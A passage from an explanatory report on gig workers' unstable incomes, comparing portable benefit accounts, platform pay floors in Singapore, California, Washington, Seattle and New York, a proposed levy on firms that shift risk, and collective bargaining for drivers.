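Couriers face a harsher form of the same problem. Nagaraj (2026), in *For Gig Workers, Portable Benefits Are Only Half the Solution*, draws on experience of policy work for the platforms Grab and Grubhub. If an app starts sending a courier fewer orders, pay and contributions fall, and the courier may earn too little to qualify. If the platform closes the courier's account, often after an automated fraud check, pay and contributions stop at once. Nagaraj wants platforms to explain such decisions and let workers challenge them.

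### Why an account is not insurance

An account only smooths its owner's income. Suppose ten translators each have 2,000 in an account, and one of them loses 20,000 of income. The ten accounts together hold enough to cover the loss, but that translator can use only 2,000, because the rest belongs to the other nine, who have lost nothing. Insurance would pool the ten contributions and pay most to whoever lost most.

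Accounts avoid the moral hazard and adverse selection that make contractors hard to insure, because no member pays for another's losses. They can therefore work when joining is voluntary. They can also pay out immediately when a client's payment is late or Ana has the flu.

An account could cover a large loss if its owner left the money there for many years. At 2,000 a year, Ana would need ten years to save 20,000, ignoring interest. But by October 2025, couriers in the Maryland pilot had withdrawn about two-thirds of the money in their accounts, and 38 percent of those surveyed said they had spent all of theirs.

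The owner could use the account to buy insurance, as Utah's lawmakers intended. But Georgia's average of $163 over six months is far too little to buy health insurance, and none of these laws creates affordable insurance against a shortage of work.

The National Employment Law Project prefers plans in which many employers contribute to shared funds. Its main example is the American screenwriters' plan. Under their 2020 agreement, studios paid at least 11.25 percent of a writer's pay towards a pension and 11.5 percent towards health cover. Together, those rates are almost six times what DoorDash paid, before allowing for tips. But the plan covers only writers who earn at least $41,000 within four consecutive quarters. A writer with Ana's income would have missed that threshold in year three. So shared funds can also fail people in a bad year if eligibility depends on earnings.

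### More security, or a weaker claim to employment?

Supporters say the accounts give contractors benefits while letting them stay independent. In Governing, Palagashvili and Jonathan Wolfson stress that the laws don't force anyone to take part or require a new government programme. They expect companies to use contributions to attract and keep workers. The Maryland survey gives this some support, since 74 percent of participants said a permanent scheme would make them more likely to keep delivering for DoorDash.

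Their case for legal certainty is plausible but largely untested. A small firm that can't afford a lawsuit has good reason to avoid anything that might make its contractors look like employees. But DoorDash ran pilots in Pennsylvania and Maryland, which have no law providing that certainty, and in Georgia a year before that state passed one. The governors supported the pilots, though, and a company might take a risk for a few months that it wouldn't take permanently. Legal risk can't be the only reason contributions are rare, because most clients have no obvious reason to pay extra for work they can already get.

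The accounts may be better suited to saving for retirement than to smoothing unstable income. Palagashvili, in *Portable Benefits and the Future of Retirement Access for Independent Workers*, points out that 17 states automatically enrol employees in retirement accounts through payroll, a system that misses most contractors. Clients' contributions could go into the same retirement accounts. Contributions of $31 a month would add up to about $11,000 over 30 years, before investment returns. But a contractor who locks money away for retirement can't use it in a month without pay.

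Critics think the accounts mainly benefit the platforms. Padin told Bloomberg Government that DoorDash's accounts were "glorified savings accounts" and that the sums were too small to matter. The couriers' own deposits were even smaller, averaging $6 each in the first months of the Pennsylvania pilot. Padin also argues that benefits are relevant evidence that workers are employees, because platforms use them to influence how people work. Uber, for example, has offered discounts on dental and eye care to delivery drivers who keep their ratings high.

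Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because it would have locked drivers into contractor status without guaranteeing them any benefits. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee make much the same objection to the federal bill.

Patrice Onwuka of the Independent Women's Forum, who drafted a model law, replies that these laws leave each state's test of employment unchanged. That fairly describes the laws in Utah and Alabama, except for the evidence they exclude. Excluding that evidence can help only the company, though nobody knows how often the exclusion would decide a case. Some proposals have gone further. According to the National Employment Law Project, DoorDash backed a Pennsylvania bill that combined benefits accounts with a rule classifying app-based drivers and couriers as contractors, which would have excluded them from the state's unemployment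 insurance.

For people with unstable income, this exclusion could matter far more than the contributions. A courier who earns $20,000 a year before tips would get $800 a year from a 4 percent contribution. An employee on the same pay who lost their job could receive about $5,000 in unemployment benefits, at half pay for 26 weeks. The courier would keep the $800 every year, and might never lose a job or qualify for the $5,000. But people most need help when they lose a lot of work, and an account like DoorDash's would then hold very little.

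Bills in Massachusetts and New Jersey would instead require companies to contribute. Uber told Bloomberg Government that it would prefer an industry-wide rule, because many of its workers work through several apps and small contributions from one app don't buy much.

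## What happened where platforms had to fund protection or guarantee pay?

Several governments already make platforms contribute to their workers' protection or guarantee a minimum rate of pay. These rules cover different losses, and most of them do nothing about a shortage of work:

| | What companies must provide | Loss addressed | Pay for waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: drivers and couriers | Pension contributions, injury cover | Low savings, work injuries | No |
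| California: drivers and couriers | Earnings floor, health stipend, accident cover | Low pay per job, insurance costs, injuries | No |
| Washington State: drivers | Minimum pay per trip, sick pay, leave premiums, injury cover | Low pay per trip, illness, family leave, injuries | No |
| Seattle: couriers | Minimum pay per delivery, sick pay | Low pay per delivery, illness | No |
| New York City: couriers | Minimum pay per hour | Low hourly pay | Usually |

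### Singapore: savings and injury cover

Singapore's parliament passed the Platform Workers Bill in September 2024 (Human Resources Online, *Platform Workers Bill passed in Singapore's Parliament*, 2024). Since January 2025, companies such as Grab and foodpanda have had to give drivers and couriers the same injury compensation that employees get (Pillai, *Singapore's platform worker protections kick in from Jan 2025*, 2024). The companies must also pay into the Central Provident Fund, a system of compulsory personal accounts for retirement, housing and health costs.

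DollarsAndSense's *Platform Workers Act* gives the example of a young worker with net earnings of S$4,000 a month in 2025. The worker contributed 10.5 percent (S$420) and the platform 3.5 percent (S$140). In 2026 the platform contributes up to 7 percent, according to the ride-hailing company Ryde's *Important Update Platform Worker PW CPF Contribution Rate Adjustment from January 2026*. Rates will keep rising until 2029, when they will match those for employees. Most employees currently contribute 20 percent and their employers 17 percent.

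The higher rates are compulsory only for people born in 1995 or later, though older workers can opt in. CPF Board's *Why are platform workers' CPF contribution rates being aligned with employees' rates* explains that the gradual increase avoids a sudden drop in take-home pay. The government also gives lower-income workers cash to help offset each year's increase. The cash covered the full increase in contributions to the main savings accounts in 2025 and will cover a quarter of that year's increase in 2028, according to Singapore's Ministry of Manpower's *CPF contributions for platform workers*.

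The injury cover is insurance, but the accounts are savings that workers can't freely withdraw in a slow month. Since 2025, the government has also paid eligible platform workers its top-up for low earners every month instead of once a year, a smaller change that helps more directly with unstable income.

### California and Washington: protection that depends on hours

California voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020. It keeps drivers and couriers as contractors but guarantees them 120 percent of the minimum wage for engaged time, which runs from accepting a job to finishing it. They also get a payment per mile for vehicle costs. At the 2026 state minimum wage of $16.90, the floor is $20.28 per engaged hour. If a worker earns less than this over a pay period, excluding tips, the company pays the difference.

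A driver who is logged in for 40 hours and spends 24 of them carrying passengers or driving to pick them up is guaranteed about $487, plus mileage. In a quiet week with ten such hours, the guarantee falls to $203, so the floor protects drivers from badly paid jobs but not from having too few jobs.

The health stipend also depends on engaged time. Drivers who buy their own health insurance get half of a set amount if they average at least 15 engaged hours a week over a quarter, and all of it at 25 hours. A driver who averages 25 hours a week logged in but only 14 engaged gets nothing. Researchers and a drivers' union surveyed about 500 drivers in 2021, and roughly one in ten said they were receiving the stipend. The union helped recruit the respondents, so they may not be typical, but the result suggests low take-up.

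*Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025) includes some evidence on couriers' pay from Jacobs and colleagues. In early 2022, couriers in two Californian metropolitan areas earned $5.93 an hour after expenses and before tips, compared with $0.48 in three areas outside the state. With tips, they earned $13.62 and $9.87 respectively. California's pay floor may explain some of the difference, though the areas also differ in other ways. Even in California, pay before tips was far below the guarantee at the time of at least $18 per engaged hour, because couriers had vehicle costs and spent unpaid time waiting.

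Washington State has set minimum pay per mile and per minute for ride-hailing trips since 2023. Drivers earn an hour of sick pay for every 40 hours spent on trips. They can also opt into the state's paid family and medical leave under a pilot that runs from July 2024 to the end of 2028. The ride-hailing company pays the premium on what they earn from driving for it. Like other workers, drivers need about 820 hours of work in a year to qualify, so those who go a long time with little work can lose access to leave as well as income. There is little published evidence on how many have opted in.

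The state drivers' law does not cover couriers, but Seattle has its own rules for them. The city introduced paid sick leave for food delivery workers in May 2023, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces App-Based Workers Paid Sick and Safe Time* (2023), and minimum pay followed in 2024.

### New York: paying couriers to wait

New York City began enforcing minimum pay for restaurant couriers in December 2023, at $17.96 an hour. The rate rose to $19.56 in April 2024 and $21.44 a year later. It normally covers time spent waiting for orders as well as delivering them. Apps can instead pay a higher rate for delivery time only. The Economic Policy Institute's *New York City's app-based delivery workers will receive a long-overdue pay raise* criticises this option as a loophole.

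The city publishes weekly averages from records that the apps have to supply. These are from NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Restaurant Delivery App Data*:

| | Last quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour, including tips | $12.12 | $22.28 |
| Tips per hour | $4.69 | $2.50 |
| Hours spent on deliveries | 861,000 | 888,000 |
| Hours spent waiting | 1,017,000 | 186,000 |
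| Deliveries | 2.67 million | 2.72 million |
| Total earnings of all couriers | $22.8 million | $23.9 million |

Couriers' hourly earnings rose 84 percent, but their total earnings rose only 5 percent. Nearly all of the hourly increase came from a fall in waiting time. If couriers had logged as many hours in late 2024 as they did a year earlier, they would have averaged about $12.70 an hour.

Earning the same amount in far fewer hours is still a gain. But part of the drop in hours may not be real, because the city counts an hour twice if a courier is logged in to two apps at once. Double counting also affects the 62 percent rise in average weekly earnings, from $209 to $340. Someone who used to earn $170 on each of two apps appears in the data as two workers earning $170 each. If that person now earns $340 on one app, average earnings appear to double although the person's income hasn't changed.

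The 2023 figures include a few weeks under the new rule, which makes the increase look smaller. The figures also have no comparison group, so they can't show how orders would have changed without the rule. Even so, they make it very unlikely that demand collapsed. By 2026 New Yorkers were placing 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than in December 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026).

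Tips fell because Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to a screen that customers saw only after delivery. The average tip fell from $3.66 per delivery in November 2023 to $1.18 just before a new law took effect in January 2026. The law requires apps to offer the option before or during checkout, and the average tip rose to $2.29 in the four weeks after it took effect.

Apps that pay for waiting time have a reason to reduce it, and they did so partly by limiting who could log in. Chamber of Progress (2026), an industry group whose members include the main delivery companies, reports that Uber Eats at one point had more than 27,000 people on its New York waiting list. A courier told Streetsblog NYC's *Maximum Rage* (2024) that Uber Eats kept him from accepting work for hours and sometimes days, which cut his weekly income from about $600 to about $300.

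The economist James Parrott, who supports the rule, sees these limits as its main strength. In the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, he argues that the apps had signed up more couriers than they needed, which kept everyone's pay low. The number making deliveries fell from 76,000 before the rule to 70,000 in late 2025, though this count includes some people twice. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) supports his argument with a computer simulation of ride-hailing in which, under a moderate minimum wage, drivers' hourly income was 15 percent higher when platforms restricted access. Restricting access helps the drivers who can log in, but people on a waiting list earn nothing from the app.

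### Seattle: paying for each delivery

Seattle's rule took effect in January 2024 and sets a minimum for each delivery:

minimum pay = the larger of $5 or ($0.44 × minutes + $0.74 × miles)

At those initial rates, a four-mile delivery that takes 20 minutes would pay at least $11.76. Companies don't have to pay for the time between deliveries, so they have less reason than in New York to limit the number of couriers.

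*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) provides the best evidence on what such a rule does. It uses records from about six months before and after the change from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. It compares 377 regular couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State, where no such rule applied. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

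| | Seattle couriers before | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month worked | About 133 | −26% |
| Wait between deliveries | 6–7 minutes | +5 minutes |
| Monthly earnings | $1,072 | None after the first month |

The lost deliveries cancelled out the higher pay per delivery. At the old rate, 100 deliveries brought in $1,037, while 74 bring in $1,031 at the new rate. Couriers also drove further between orders, and An and colleagues found no evidence that they worked fewer hours, although those estimates are imprecise. Occasional couriers got the same increase per delivery without a clear fall in deliveries. They may have gained about $19 a month, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

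Orders fell partly because DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart added fees of about $5 to Seattle deliveries. An and colleagues also think higher pay attracted new couriers, so all couriers waited longer for orders. They cite research on Uber, where higher fares brought in more drivers and left hourly earnings unchanged.

Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Within three months, newcomers were making most of the deliveries in Seattle, while elsewhere in the state existing couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. But newcomers' deliveries grew at about the same rate in both places. The difference arose because deliveries by existing couriers fell in Seattle. Lower demand and the way apps share out orders could each explain part of that fall. Parrott suspects that some companies made changes to turn drivers against the rule.

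GeekWire reports that Seattle officials dispute the study's pessimistic conclusions. Gridwise covers only about a tenth of drivers and probably over-represents the busiest. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research* instead uses company records for all 92,801 couriers who worked for the five largest companies in the first 18 months. Average pay for all time online, after expenses and before tips, rose from $15.29 an hour in the first half of 2024 to $16.29 a year later. Weekly orders rose by 3.2 percent.

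But all the city's records begin after the rule took effect. Orders could have dropped in February 2024 and then grown by 3.2 percent from the lower level. The city compares current pay with an outside estimate from a different sample, which put pay before the rule at as little as $3.17 an hour. The city's data are therefore more useful for measuring what couriers earn now than what the rule changed, and An and colleagues' study is the better source on changes in the first six months.

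Higher pay might not lengthen drivers' waits if it also attracts customers. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) found that Lyft's voluntary earnings floor led more people to book rides, and that drivers spent more of their time carrying passengers. The researchers suggest that voluntary floors could replace compulsory ones. But a company is likely to choose a floor that suits its business, and can withdraw it when conditions change.

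### Did monthly income become steadier?

Nobody knows, because neither city's figures nor An and colleagues' main results show how much each courier's income varies from month to month.

In a press release, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) said that workers earned "better, more predictable wages", and quoted a courier who said his income was more stable. The claim rests mainly on the make-up of couriers' earnings. Basic pay now accounts for more than 85 percent of them, whereas tips accounted for as much as 49 percent before the rule. But most apps already showed couriers the total for an order, including the tip, before they accepted it. Tips may have become harder to predict on apps that now ask for them after delivery. And a courier who knows what an order pays still doesn't know how many orders will come.

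The effects could also differ between workers in the same city. New York's rule has probably made income steadier for couriers with regular access to an app, because the app pays for quiet hours, but it may have made income less stable for those with irregular access. Researchers could test this with the data An and colleagues used. They could measure how much each courier's monthly earnings varied before and after the rule, then compare the change with that for couriers elsewhere.

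### Should firms that shift risk pay a levy?

The philosophers Friedemann Bieber and Jakob Moggia think firms should pay for the insecurity they create. They identify five ways firms pass the risk of falling demand to workers: short contracts, variable hours, variable pay, short-notice schedules and less insurance.

In *Gig Work, Planning Agency, and the Relevance of Outside Options* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Bieber argues that the problem with unstable work goes beyond low pay, because it can also make it hard to plan a life. Someone who doesn't know next year's income can't safely take on a mortgage, and someone with an unpredictable schedule can't commit to an evening course. Bieber accepts that this depends on the worker's alternatives. A student who drives to pay for a holiday can turn down bad offers, but a single parent who needs the money for rent may have to take almost anything.

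Boily (2020), in *Risk Shifts in the Gig Economy*, explains the two parts of Bieber and Moggia's proposed Principle of Inverse Coverage. Firms would pay a tax for the harm they cause by shifting risk, much as a carbon tax charges for pollution. The revenue would fund insurance to steady gig workers' incomes. Bieber and Moggia prefer this to a basic income funded by everyone, which would spread the firms' risk across the whole population.

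The argument for charging a firm is strongest when the firm used to bear the risk itself. If an agency moves its staff translators to freelance contracts, it saves their pay in quiet months, and a levy would take back some of that saving. The levy is less convincing as insurance. According to Boily, payments would fall when a worker's hours fell, so that people still had a reason to work. If Ana charged 40 an hour, a payment of 5 for each hour worked would give her 3,750 in year three. But she would get 750 of that in January, her best month, and nothing in the four months when she had no income. To steady her income, the levy would have to fund one of the designs that pay out when work is scarce, and under those designs it is hard to check why a worker has little work.

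### Who would bear the cost?

A law can decide who hands over a levy, but not who bears its cost. If Ana's clients owed a 5 percent levy on everything they paid her and she kept her rates, they would pay an extra 1,500 on her 30,000 in year three. If they refused to spend more than before, she would have to cut her fees to about 28,570, in effect paying the levy herself. She may not be able to refuse that cut if clients choose more on price than they used to, as the Upwork evidence suggests. A levy on human translators but not on machine translation would also give clients another reason to use AI.

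In New York, the apps' weekly spending on couriers' pay rose by $7.3 million between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. They also collected $5.7 million more a week in fees from customers and $1.8 million more from restaurants, enough to cover the whole increase. Customers gave $6.1 million less a week in tips, which offset their higher fees and left couriers with only about $1.2 million more in pay and tips combined. Some of the extra fees came from growth in orders, so the companies may not have passed on the entire cost. Still, the figures suggest that a levy on platforms might not come out of their profits.

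Whether the levy eliminates work that people want depends on how much customers cut back when prices rise. An and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10 percent rise in New York ride-hailing fares reduced trips on a route by about 7 percent. At that rate, a levy that raised fares by 2 percent would reduce drivers' trips by a little over 1 percent.

Losing that work would matter, because many people value it. Fisher (2024), in *Worker Welfare in the Gig Economy*, estimates that couriers in Britain gain an average of £1,000 a month from delivery work, compared with their alternatives. Fisher also finds that couriers misjudge the benefits of the work, which reduces their potential gain by a fifth. The high average suggests that a small levy wouldn't drive most couriers out, but it is also a good reason not to set the levy so high that the work disappears. Bieber accepts that customers might have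 to pay more for deliveries, but thinks the higher price would arguably be fairer.

### Clients who hire one project at a time

A few large companies control most platform work, which makes it easy to regulate. In Seattle, five companies handle the vast majority of deliveries, and more than 85 percent of their couriers work through only one app. The apps already record the length and price of every job. Seattle's pay rule applies only to companies with at least 250 workers worldwide.

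Ana might work for five agencies and a dozen occasional clients, none of which sees all her work. With a similar size limit, a restaurant owner who needs a menu translated once wouldn't have to register and file returns. But the limit would also exempt small agencies that depend on freelancers, and give large ones a reason to buy through small intermediaries.

The moral argument for the levy is also weaker for the restaurant owner, because the owner would never have employed a translator and so has not shifted any risk to Ana. A levy that charged clients more for irregular orders would charge this owner the highest rate, because a one-off order is the most irregular kind. A low, flat percentage on all contract payments would be simpler and harder to avoid. But it would also charge clients who send Ana steady work every month for insecurity they don't cause.

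Online marketplaces could collect the levy for small clients. Bieber distinguishes platforms like Uber, which sell a service themselves, from "broker platforms" like TaskRabbit, where workers set their prices and choose their clients. A broker could add the levy to each payment as easily as it deducts its commission. But the clients who found Ana on a marketplace could avoid the levy by paying her directly, as some already do to avoid the commission.

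Minimum pay is even harder to apply to professional contractors. An app can time a delivery, but Ana's client sees only the finished translation. If the law required 30 an hour and the client offered 600, Ana and the client could agree to record 20 hours, however long the work took. An and colleagues cite an experiment by Horton (2025) in which an online labour market imposed minimum hourly wages on randomly chosen job postings. Clients hired more selectively and bought fewer hours for each job, which largely offset the higher hourly wage.

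### What could drivers bargain for?

Collective bargaining lets workers negotiate over problems that a fixed pay formula misses. In November 2024, Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain as a group without making them employees. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) reports that California passed a similar law in October 2025 and Illinois did so in August 2026. Campaigners say these laws cover 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, 800,000 in California and 100,000 in Illinois.

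The Massachusetts drivers' union won certification in May 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. It could seek pay for waiting time, which a minimum rate per trip leaves out, or notice before a company closes a driver's account. It could also ask for a limit on new drivers, which might have protected existing couriers' earnings in Seattle. But such a limit would benefit current members at the expense of people who want to start driving, including those who have just lost other work.

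Fong worries that bargaining without employee status could legitimise Uber and Lyft's business model while leaving drivers without a minimum wage. The Canadian province of British Columbia instead changed its law in 2023 to treat platform workers as employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in the city of Victoria then unionised and won a contract in April 2026, the first of its kind in North America. One contract covering 1,000 people is little evidence of how either approach would affect the stability of drivers' incomes.

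Professional contractors would find it harder to follow either route. Drivers can negotiate with two companies that set most of the fares, while translators sell to thousands of clients. Independent businesses in the United States can also break competition law by agreeing on their prices. Massachusetts deals with this by supervising the drivers' negotiations. Ana and her colleagues have no such protection, so if they jointly refused to work for less than 0.12 a word, they could be sued for price-fixing.
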